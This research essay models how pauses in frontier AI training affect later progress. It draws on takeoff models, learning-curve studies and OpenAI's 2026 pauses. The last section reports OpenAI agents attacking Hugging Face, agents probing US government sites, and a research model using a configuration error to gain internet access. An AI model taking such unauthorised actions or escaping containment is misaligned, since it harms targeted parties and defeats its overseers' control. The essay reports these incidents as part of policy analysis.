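*GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, instead multiply software efficiency, S, by training compute to get effective compute, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). If training compute means all the compute a developer has used so far, C, then effective compute is C × S, the product of two stocks. Multiplying them is convenient and makes little difference while both stocks grow steadily. But it has the odd consequence that a new algorithm raises the value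 of every operation the developer has ever run, including those run years earlier with worse methods.

The product C × S gives an odd result for a pause. Suppose training stops for a year but research continues, and software becomes three times as efficient. Effective compute triples under C × S, but in the flow model E does not change, because nobody has trained anything with the new methods. Some of the improvement is real, since developers can find better ways to run the models they have, but a better pretraining method doesn't improve models that have already been trained unless someone retrains them.

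### A tenfold cut in compute

A large, lasting cut in compute shows the difference better than a pause does. For example, a developer might lose 90% of the compute it uses for research and training, with the loss spread evenly across experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

The product C × S has no term for the rate of training, so the modeller has to choose how losing nine-tenths of a developer's compute affects C. Dividing C by ten exaggerates the damage, because it immediately removes nine-tenths of the developer's effective compute, although the developer still has its best model and can go on using and improving it. Keeping C and letting it grow more slowly understates the damage. S still rises and upgrades all the old training, so progress slows by only about half, or less. But the developer must use compute to benefit from a new algorithm, and it has only a tenth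 as much as before.

In the flow model, T falls tenfold and r falls tenfold with it. Then r is below n, so r climbs again. It doesn't return to its old level, because having less compute for experiments slows software improvement and so lowers n too.

Some algebra shows where it settles. Suppose software efficiency grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^β, where β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The cut reduces research effort by a factor k, which is less than ten if effort responds less than proportionally to compute. Let N be the factor by which progress ends up slower. Compare the two developers at the same level of effective compute, with hardware no longer growing in either case. The poorer developer has a tenth of the training flow but is only N times slower, and since r = (T × S) ÷ E, it must by then have 10/N times as much software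 efficiency. It has had more time to collect improvements. The further ones are therefore harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β, which gives

N = k × (10/N)^β

and, solving for N,

N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If improvements don't get harder, β is 0 and the slowdown is k. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. With a hypothetical k = 4 and β = 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

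In simulations with the AI Futures Project's model, altered to use the flow equation, cutting a developer's compute tenfold and then holding it constant slows progress by a factor of about 6 in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is relative to a developer whose compute and staff stop growing at some milestone, not to today's pace. The timing of the cut makes surprisingly little difference. With the other settings at their medians, the factor ranges from 5.2 to about 6 depending on the capability level at which compute falls, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before full coding automation. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

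A developer whose compute is cut to a tenth keeps more than a tenth of its speed, but it stays slower until the cut ends. A pause is harsher while it lasts, because training stops altogether, but the developer gets compute back afterward. The lasting delay depends on how much it gets back.

### A one-year pause in figures

Suppose the amount of training a developer's hardware allows quadruples each year, and its software efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so n is ln 12 per year (ln is the natural logarithm). Training then stops for one year. Afterwards, hardware and software resume growing at their usual rates from whatever levels they have reached.

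One number, R, is enough to describe the restart. R is the value of T × S at the restart divided by its value just before the pause. Since E does not change during the pause, R is also the restart speed.

If everything stands still during the year, including chip supply and research, R = 1, as in the cumulative-inputs model. Progress resumes at its normal speed, and every later milestone is 12 months late.

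If hardware keeps growing but software research stops, then R = 4. The developer restarts at four times its normal speed and recovers some of the lost year. It can't recover all of it, because software is a year behind and, by assumption, never grows faster than threefold a year. Far in the future, the developer has a third of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Making up a factor of three at the normal rate takes ln 3 ÷ ln 12 of a year, or about 5.3 months.

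If hardware and software both keep growing and only training stops, then R = 12, so progress restarts at twelve times its normal speed and the delay fades to nothing. The developer loses only the effective compute it would have built up during the pause, which soon becomes negligible next to the much larger amounts it adds later.

A single formula covers all of these cases. For a pause of length P and a milestone that was due a time m after the pause began,

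delay = P − (ln R)/n + (1/n) × ln[1 + (R − 1) × e^(−nm)]

The last term shrinks as m grows, so it is the part of the delay that fades. The rest, P − (ln R)/n, is permanent. Dividing by P gives the share of the pause that developers eventually recover:

recovered share in the long run = (ln R) ÷ (nP)

The numerator of this fraction is the growth in hardware and software during the pause, and the denominator is the growth that would have happened without it. If 56% of the usual growth continues, as when only hardware grows, developers eventually make up 56% of the pause. Slower growth reduces this share proportionally. If research stops and chips only double during the year instead of quadrupling, the recovered share is 0.28 and the permanent delay is about 8.7 months.

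| What grows during the pause | Restart speed | Delay of a milestone due in month 3 | Due in month 12 | Due in month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Software only | 3 | 10.2 months | 7.4 months | 6.7 months |
| Hardware only | 4 | 9.9 months | 6.4 months | 5.3 months |
| Hardware and software | 12 | 9.3 months | 3.1 months | 1 day |

The bottom row is close to the calendar-time model. Under that model, the milestone due in month 12 arrives on time. Here it is about three months late, because developers still need time to do the training, even with twelve times the flow of inputs. The faster the inputs grow, the smaller this difference becomes. If n were enormous, milestones due during the pause would all arrive at the moment it ended and later ones would be on time, exactly as in the calendar-time model. The two pure models are therefore the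 extremes of this formula, with the cumulative-inputs model assuming no growth during the pause and the calendar-time model corresponding to very fast growth in all inputs.

The bursts are short. Progress that restarts at twelve times the normal speed slows to about four times after a month, twice after three months and 1.4 times after six. Even so, more than six months' worth of normal progress happens in the first month. When only hardware has grown, the first month brings about three months' worth.

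Using the product C × S instead would mostly change the figures during the pause and just after it. When hardware and software both grow, the developer in the flow model is 12 months behind its old trend on the day training resumes. With the product, it is 6.7 months behind, because the product applies a year of new software to the old training runs. Three months later, the delay is 3.3 months in the flow model and 3.7 months with the product, and in both it keeps shrinking to zero.

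The flow model also simplifies by treating all training as one continuous run, whereas developers sometimes start a new model from scratch. Starting again loses little time if T × S has grown twelvefold, because a new run would pass the old total in about 12 days, but it would take more than three months if nothing had grown. The model therefore understates the disadvantage of having little compute, and a real tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than in the simulations.

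The growth rates are illustrative, but not far from current ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The lower figure may be a better estimate of the growth that would continue under a ban on training, because part of the growth in training compute comes from larger and longer runs. When software research stops, replacing the fourfold growth in hardware with 2.5-fold raises the permanent delay from 5.3 months to 6.5, and replacing it with fivefold lowers the delay to 4.9.

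The figure for software growth matters more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that in most simulations with the AI Futures Project's model, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software. With the threefold annual growth in software efficiency used above, software accounts for slightly less than half of progress. If software efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, a year without research would leave a permanent delay of 7.5 months. As software's share of progress rises, a pause achieves more by stopping research and less by stopping the supply of chips.

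### When AI speeds up its own development

All of this assumes that hardware and software grow at steady rates. During takeoff, growth would accelerate because better AI would speed up the research that produces the next AI. This might change the arithmetic completely, because a developer that pauses just before an acceleration seems to lose more than one that pauses during steady progress.

Gan's model of the takeoff period allows for the acceleration. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at its end. It rises at the speed

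dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is all the compute a developer has, and x is the share it uses for research on capabilities. The exponent ε determines how much faster research goes with more compute. Gan sets it to one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The function φ(F) is the speed-up from AI doing research. Given the same compute, AI at the end of the takeoff period in the scenario does research ten times as fast as AI at the start.

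Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, whatever the developer does. With ε at one half, research capacity, (xK)^ε, therefore doubles every 12 months. Its growth rate, γ, is (ln 2)/12 per month.

To find out when a milestone arrives, move everything that depends on capability to one side of the equation and everything that depends on the date to the other:

dF ÷ φ(F) = (constant) × e^(γt) dt

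Adding up the left side from 0 to some milestone gives the accumulated research capacity needed to reach that milestone, which is the same whenever the developer reaches it. Adding up the right side gives the research capacity the developer has accumulated by date t, which is proportional to e^(γt) − 1 if the developer never pauses.

A pause that starts at date z and lasts δ months means missing some of this accumulation. On the same scale, the missing amount is

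C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

where C is now research capacity, not the training compute of the earlier product. The developer has to make up C before it reaches any later milestone. If t₀ is the milestone's date without the pause and t_p its date with the pause, then

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + C

e^(γt) doubles every 12 months, rising from 1 at the start to 2.83 at month 18, when the takeoff period would end without a pause. A 12-month pause at the start loses C = 2 − 1 = 1. The last milestone then arrives when e^(γt) reaches 3.83, at month 23.2, about 5.2 months late. The developer gets from the restart to the last milestone in about 11.2 months instead of 18, because it restarts with twice the research capacity it had at the beginning.

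If the same pause starts at month 12, the loss is C = 4 − 2 = 2, and the last milestone arrives at month 27.3, about 9.3 months late. The later pause leaves more delay because there is less time to recover: the milestone was due only six months after the pause began, compared with 18 months in the other case. For a 12-month pause, the delay depends only on that interval, so any milestone due six months after the pause starts is 9.3 months late, whether the pause comes early in the takeoff period or near its end.

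φ has disappeared from the result. It appears in the price of each milestone, and the price does not depend on when the developer pays it. A developer that restarts after a year has the same AI systems to help with its research as it had before the pause, and at every later level of capability it has the same help as it would have had at that level without a pause. The acceleration arrives later, but it is the same acceleration. So the formula holds however strongly AI speeds up research, as long as the speed-up depends only on the capability already reached. It would fail under a rule that made developers use older models for their research, because then the speed-up would depend on dates as well.

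The acceleration still matters because it helps determine how long the takeoff period lasts, and hence how long the delay has to fade. If the period would take nine months at full speed, with research capacity still doubling yearly, a 12-month pause at the start leaves the last milestone about 8.1 months late. If it would take 36 months, a slow case that Gan also runs, the delay is only 2.0 months. With faster self-improvement, less of the delay from a given pause fades, at least up to that milestone.

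The growth of research capacity matters about as much. Suppose the takeoff period still lasts 18 months without a pause. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, research capacity would quadruple every year and the early pause would leave a delay of 2.8 months. With ε at a quarter, the delay would be 7.6 months. If research capacity didn't grow at all, the delay would be the full 12 months. Gan uses this last case elsewhere in the paper to represent a pause during which compute also stops growing.

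The same growth lets a rival catch up faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at once. If both countries pause for 24 months and the follower then resumes in secret, it needs 5.74 months to close the same capability gap. Its research capacity has quadrupled by then, but the catch-up time falls only by about half. This is partly because the follower at first gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and these don't spread faster when it has more chips.

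These figures describe a scenario, and Gan says that its inputs are judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, says it is highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff period. Its published median forecasts for the same period range from 9 to 18 months, and Gan notes that the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The value of ε and the tenfold speed-up are also assumptions. The formula for t_p doesn't depend on these particular values, but it assumes that compute grows at the same rate during the pause as before it.

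Gan's early pause leaves 5.2 months of delay and the worked example with growing hardware leaves 5.3, but the similarity is a coincidence. The 5.3-month delay is permanent and applies to every distant milestone, because software stays a year behind, while Gan's delay is still shrinking when the takeoff period ends. Gan's formula has the same form as the bottom row of the table, in which hardware and software both keep growing. Its delay fades much more slowly than in that row because research capacity doubles each year, whereas T × S grows twelvefold.

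### Closing a gap in algorithms

In the worked example, a year without software research leaves software a year behind forever. But developers would resume that research with far more compute for experiments than they had when they stopped, so they might well find new algorithms faster for a while.

An equation that economists use for the production of ideas can say how much faster. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker apply it to AI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Let A be software efficiency, which they call the algorithmic multiplier, and let Q be experiment compute. Then

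dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × Q^λ

The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when developers have more experiment compute. As before, β measures how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithms, g, which is proportional to Q^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows at the rate q, then

dg/dt = g × (λq − βg)

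This has the same form as the equation for r in the flow model. The growth rate of algorithms rises when it is below (λ/β) × q and falls when it is above, so in the long run it settles at that value, which is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that if training and experiment compute grow half as fast, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete also grows half as fast.

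The equation also shows how quickly a gap closes. It can be rearranged to say that A^β is a running total of Q^λ. A halt to research leaves a hole of fixed size in that total, while the total itself goes on growing at the rate λq. As a proportion of the total, the hole therefore shrinks at the rate λq, and its half-life is

half-life = (ln 2) ÷ (λq)

Whitfill and colleagues put this half-life "on the order of months" because compute is growing fast. They don't need a more exact figure for their forecasts. If experiment compute quadruples every year, the half-life is six months when λ is 1 and a year when λ is one half.

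In the six-month case, with β also equal to 1, suppose all research on algorithms stops for a year while the compute for experiments keeps growing. At the restart, software efficiency is a quarter of what it would have been, and research then runs at four times its usual speed. An efficiency level that was due 12 months after the start of the pause arrives about 4.8 months late, one due after 24 months is 1.5 months late, and one due after three years is less than two weeks late. Given enough time, the permanent delay of 5.3 months in the worked example therefore disappears as well. That delay came from the assumption that software efficiency triples every year after the restart, however much experiment compute developers have.

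If experiment compute instead stays fixed during the same year-long pause, the same equation has researchers finding ideas at their old rate when they return, and every later algorithm arrives a full year late. A pause therefore causes a lasting delay only if it stops an input from growing as well as from being used; otherwise the delay fades. This holds for chips in the flow model and for research capacity in Gan's model. It explains why two bans that halt the same training and research can have very different effects if only one also limits the factories and budgets that supply them.

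The half-life of months is somewhat optimistic for developers. Whitfill and colleagues note that it gets slightly longer when compute grows more slowly. Their forecasts also assume that new compute turns into better models at once, although developers first have to run experiments and train the models. The main version of the equation also leaves out people and treats experiment compute as the only limit on research.

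In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to their model. They cite estimates that staff account for about two-thirds of research effort at OpenAI and compute for one-third, and that the company's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With staff included, halving the growth of compute alone would reduce the growth of capability by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple version. The effect on recovery from a pause is larger. If experiment compute quadruples every year and λ is 1, the half-life of a gap in algorithms rises from six months to nearly eleven.

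Halting staff growth can also make part of an otherwise temporary delay permanent. Suppose that during a one-year pause, compute keeps growing at its usual rate but companies stop adding researchers. Research effort then grows by only about 59% of its usual amount. By the same rule as before, developers eventually make up 59% of the year, and their algorithms stay about 4.9 months late.

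## Can past data separate time from accumulated inputs?

A one-year pause can delay AI progress by twelve months or by almost nothing, depending on whether progress follows a running total of inputs or the date. Economists have faced the same choice for manufactured goods since the 1930s, with far more data than anyone has for AI. Most of that data can't separate the two explanations, because in most industries the running total has grown so steadily that it is nearly interchangeable with the date.

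### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a factory builds more of them. In its general form, Wright's law is

y = B × x^(−w)

where y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), and B and w are constants. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

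Moore's law is best known as a claim about computer chips, but researchers also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

y = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law and Moore's law are the two pure models of a pause, with unit cost in place of capability. If a factory shuts for a year, under Wright's law a unit costs the same when the factory reopens as when it closed, because cumulative production has not changed. Under Moore's law, the cost has fallen by a normal year's amount.

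As long as production grows steadily, though, nobody can tell the two laws apart, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate g:

x = A × e^(gt)

Solving for the date gives t = ln(x/A) ÷ g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

y = B × e^(−(m/g) × ln(x/A)) = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. So even if costs fall purely because time passes, a graph of cost against cumulative production looks exactly as Wright's law predicts. The algebra also works in the other direction: if costs fall purely because of experience, they still trace a smooth curve over time.

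In the 41 years of solar panel data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), for example, prices fell at a rate of about 0.12 a year and cumulative production grew at about 0.32. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, and so does estimating w directly from prices and production. The price decline can be described equally well as about 11% a year or about 23% with every doubling of production. These descriptions differ only in what they imply would have happened if production had stopped.

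### Forecasts for 62 technologies

Real production is never perfectly smooth, so with enough data one law might still predict better than the other. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data on each.

The study used hindcasting. For every possible starting year, it fitted each of several competing laws to the data available by then, forecast the costs of later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

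Errors grew with the length of the forecast at a similar pace for every law. By the central estimates, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best. Moore's law was slightly worse at long range, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws.

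Wright's law also had an advantage in this comparison. It predicts cost from cumulative production, so its forecasts used the amount factories actually went on to make, whereas Moore's law forecasts used only the date. Even with this extra information, the Wright's law forecasts were only slightly more accurate.

Someone forecasting the effect of a pause would most want a formula with both a time term and an experience term. Nagy and colleagues also tried one, but dropped it because its predictions had large and erratic errors even though it fitted past data well. When time and experience increase together, a regression can attribute progress to them in almost any proportion and still fit the past.

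Nagy and colleagues note that annual production in their database rarely fell by much, so more data of the same kind would have helped little. A near-tie between the laws in industries that kept growing is weak evidence about an industry that stops.

It may seem surprising that ordinary booms and slumps don't break the tie. Lafond and colleagues explain why. Cumulative production is a sum over many years, so one bad year hardly changes it. If annual production grows at an average rate g with random ups and downs, then approximately

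variance of growth in cumulative production = variance of growth in annual production × tanh(g/2)

Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, cumulative production always grows more steadily than annual production. For DRAM, a type of computer memory, the growth rate of annual production typically differed from its average by about 25 percentage points. The formula predicts 14 points for cumulative production, and the actual figure is 13. The smoothing is stronger in slow-growing industries. With production growing at 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as that of annual production.

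In a dataset of 51 technologies, which overlaps with the one Nagy and colleagues used, Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law can forecast clearly better only when the growth rate of cumulative production varies a good deal, which it seldom does. They mention earlier studies that found a bigger difference, but in opposite directions. A 2008 study found experience a vastly better predictor than time. A 2016 study found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

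### American war production

Ordinary data can also mislead because falling prices raise sales. Suppose a product gets 5% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to sales. Sales rise by 1% for every 1% fall in price, and by another 5% a year as the population gets richer. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and anyone who compares costs with cumulative production will find w = 0.5, meaning that each doubling seems to cut costs by 29%, even though experience contributed nothing. AI has the same problem, since better models attract the revenue and investment that pay for more compute.

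A good test therefore needs production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, and from 1942 officials placed contracts mainly according to speed of delivery and spare capacity. Output rose steeply, levelled off, and then fell before the war ended, so time, output and cumulative output moved together much less closely than in most peacetime data.

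The researchers assembled three datasets. The first contains the labour hours needed per unit each month for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and Ford Motor Company products. The second contains an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that one of the researchers found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. For the unit costs and contract prices, the researchers also estimated how much experience manufacturers had before the war.

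Their main regression explains the change in cost from one month to the next:

change in log cost = α + β × (change in log cumulative output) + γ × (change in log monthly output) + noise

The coefficient β measures the effect of experience, and γ measures economies of scale, which were negligible. The constant α, the time trend, measures how much the cost would change in a month when experience did not grow, which is the quantity that matters for a pause.

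| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Share due to the time trend | Implied lasting delay from a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 33% | 8.0 months |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 60% | 4.8 months |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 54% | 5.5 months |

The last column uses these shares to estimate how much of the progress lost in a pause would be recovered. If a factory stops making a product for a year and then resumes its old growth, the time trend has continued but experience is a year behind, so the recovered share equals the time trend's share of the usual progress. On this evidence, manufacturers would recover between a third and three-fifths of the progress lost in a one-year halt, and the rest of the loss would be permanent.

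The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions". These proportions are less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers analyse the level of labour hours instead of the monthly changes, the time trend shrinks from about 29% a year to between 5% and 7%, and is no longer statistically significant. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. The estimates also depend on how much is assumed to have been made before the war, though no plausible assumption raises the time trend's share above about 70%.

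Nobody can also observe the cost of a product while no one is making it. The data contain only slowdowns, so researchers have to extrapolate from these to estimate the effect of a complete stop. Ford was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month in September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling. This is evidence against the idea that costs depend on the current rate of production, but it fits both the idea that they depend on time and the idea that they depend on cumulative production, because both were still increasing. An earlier study found that productivity on Boeing's B-17 bomber stopped improving when production slowed, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say that this result does not hold generally in their data.

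### What the time trend may hide

The time trend in this regression captures everything that made all the products cheaper at the same rate, regardless of how many a factory had built. The most obvious candidate is research. Federal research spending grew very fast during the war, but the researchers could not find monthly figures for individual products. They think leaving research out probably exaggerates both the time trend and the effect of experience, although much military research aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones.

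Progress that seems to come from the passage of time, or from practice, can also come from machinery that somebody had to pay for and build. A later analysis of the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, found that productivity rose mostly because the yards got more equipment. A study of new manufacturing plants likewise found that the effect of calendar time disappeared once it accounted for the age of the machines.

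This limits what the wartime figures imply about AI. When Ford cut production of one armoured car, the rest of the war economy was still running near full capacity, and research continued. The time trend is therefore a reasonable guide to a pause by a single company, or to a ban so narrow that most of the industry carries on. A pause that also stopped research and the building of chip factories would stop part of the trend, so more of the delay would last than the table implies, though it is hard to say how much more. The researchers added total war production to the regression to test whether factories learned from each other's output, and found no consistent effect.

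Unit cost is also an imperfect stand-in for AI capability. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Boeing's Seattle plant built 6,981 B-17 bombers, and the company had frozen the basic design after 134. An AI developer trains a few large models and changes the design each time, so it gets much less practice at the same task. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that their results may not apply to products that go through successive designs.

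The closest AI equivalent to a wartime cost curve is probably the cost of running a model of a given quality, which can fall while frontier training is banned. But a developer can also train a more capable model by spending more on a single training run, whereas a shipyard that spends more gets more ships of the same kind. If developers can accumulate chips during a pause, they have a way to catch up that the wartime data don't measure.

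### The search for a pause followed by catch-up

Heninger, who works on the history of technology for AI Impacts, took a more direct approach in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. He looked for technologies that had stopped improving for outside reasons and then caught up. He examined several hundred graphs from a collection of 21 case studies of technological progress and from the Performance Curve Database, which also supplied the data for Nagy and colleagues.

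He looked for a clear upward trend, followed by a flat stretch and then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found something like this pattern, he checked whether an outside event had caused the flat stretch and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers set records regularly until 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work. They set one more in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, and then the record rose extremely fast for two years. Engines were the crucial input, and engineers had kept improving them in the meantime. They developed the jet engine for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first set the record in 1963.

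This is much what the overhang argument predicts, though the record did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. It also took years for anyone to use the new engines after they came on the market. Heninger points out that record attempts had little economic or military value and attracted little money. A better-funded field might have adopted jet engines sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

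Optical cables fit the shape even better, but he rejected them because the technology itself caused their capacity to level off and then shoot back up to its earlier trend. Engineers usually needed one major change to move from one generation of cable to the next. The move from the third generation to the fourth required three at once, which took longer but produced a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators have a similar history, with new designs replacing ones that had run out of room for improvement. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops developers who could otherwise have made progress.

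Alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is an example of a ban that was later lifted. Other industries became more efficient in those years, and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so American producers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger could not find cost figures for both before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in price, but many other things affect how much people drink.

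His last comparison is with nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules helped push costs up. Advocates of looser rules hope to return to roughly the construction costs of the 1960s, about a tenth of today's. They don't expect the far lower costs that the old trend would have produced by now. This comparison shows only what people expect to happen after a restriction ends.

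Heninger offers three explanations for finding so little, and calls them speculative. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. The guidelines that replaced it were strict, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Second, a ban discourages investors and skilled people, who may not return. Third, if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly without it. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so their absence did not slow engine development, but AI is a major part of the market for graphics processors.

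All three are reasons why inputs might not be available after a ban. They don't imply that developers would fail to catch up if the inputs had kept growing and the ban actually ended. In the one case where Heninger could show that an important input had improved throughout an outside interruption, developers quickly recovered much of the lost progress. His search is therefore better evidence about how often the conditions for catch-up occur than about what happens when they do.

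It also gives no success rate, because he picked out graphs by their shape and doesn't report how many technologies suffered an outside interruption and then failed to catch up. One partial recovery out of fifty such interruptions would be strong evidence against overhang, but one out of three would mean very little. Nagy and colleagues remark that production in the database rarely fell much, so there may have been few interruptions to find. Many of the other graphs had no clear trend for a technology to return to.

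### What the record of AI progress shows

The data on AI progress have the same defect as the data on solar panels. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* notes that compute and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Task length doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate. Sahal's algebra therefore applies directly, and a formula based on the date fits task length as well as one based on compute.

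Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the same family to isolate the effect of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 models share one set of training methods, as do Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but the larger models in each family used much more compute. Any difference in ability within a family should therefore come from compute, not from better algorithms or a later date.

For most of the models, the researchers estimated task length from scores on standard benchmarks. They then grouped the data by model family and benchmark and fit a line to each group, relating the logarithm of task length to the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every group. This shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

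The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same body of text, so the largest had less data than it needed to make full use of its size. The researchers adjusted for this by calculating how much compute an ideally balanced training run would have needed to reach the same result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

The slope after this adjustment is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes tasks about 2.8 times as long. From 2019 to 2025, however, ten times the compute went with tasks roughly ten times as long. Training compute alone therefore explains much less than all of the historical relationship. The researchers attribute the rest to better algorithms, which they estimate made each unit of training compute about 3.5 times as effective every year, with a very wide 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

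The slope also gives a rough check on how much progress developers could recover with chips alone. Suppose a pause stops all training and research for a year while the compute available for a training run quadruples. With the old algorithms, the first large run after the pause would produce a model with about 1.9 times the previous task length. On the seven-month trend, that equals a little over six months of progress, so developers would still be between five and six months behind. This is close to the 5.3-month delay in the earlier worked example with growing hardware.

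That calculation assumes the slope holds for models much larger than the ones tested. The researchers admit that two families are not decisive and that some levelling off remains after the adjustment. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. If that curve is right, extra chips would add less at the frontier, and developers would recover less of the delay.

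The more basic limitation is that both sides of the dispute about pauses can accept the result. Supporters of the calendar-time view agree that compute improves models, but they argue that it will be cheaper and more plentiful by the time a pause ends. Comparing large and small models of the same generation cannot show whether that is true, or whether algorithms would have kept improving. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, as in the idea-production equation. But this compute has also grown smoothly, so a steady improvement with time would also fit the record. The researchers say that their test does not single out their model.

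### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Smooth growth makes it hard to separate time from accumulated inputs, so an actual interruption should be more informative. OpenAI announced two interruptions within six weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) cited an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

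The second pause followed an incident on September 20. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and letting them use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

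Eleven days is too short to distinguish the calendar-time model from the cumulative-inputs model. With task length doubling every seven months, eleven days of progress increases it by about 4%. A difference that small would be undetectable, because developers release AI models at irregular intervals and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released its next one.

If OpenAI appears to have lost no time, the reason may be that little of its work stopped. ChatGPT and the service that sells other businesses access to OpenAI's models ran as usual during the September pause, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Revenue kept coming in, and neither pause stopped chip factories or rival developers. On September 1, two weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described further tests of Astra and the safeguards it would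 need for release. OpenAI's researchers had already shown that they could move much of their work to other models that summer, when tighter rules covered only Astra models.

The September pause could also have delayed the AI model being trained by more than the eleven days the pause lasted. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI will not restart the training run involved in the incident and will begin a new one, with more measures to keep the model on task. Neither pure model of progress allows for this. In the cumulative-inputs model, the total stays constant during a pause, but here part of it was discarded. If the lasting delay to that AI model is longer than the pause, the recovered share is negative.

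KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training before resuming. Like the halt to recombinant DNA research, this pause ended with stricter rules than before. The new rules could slow training and new chips could speed it up, so a change in its pace after the pause may not be due to the pause.

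OpenAI could learn more from its own records than outsiders can from release dates. It knows when it expected each training run to finish and how capable it expected the result to be. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge. If it recorded its forecasts before the next pause and published them afterwards, researchers could at least measure how late each milestone came and check which chips, staff and experiments had been available in the meantime.

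## Do chips and money keep growing during a pause?

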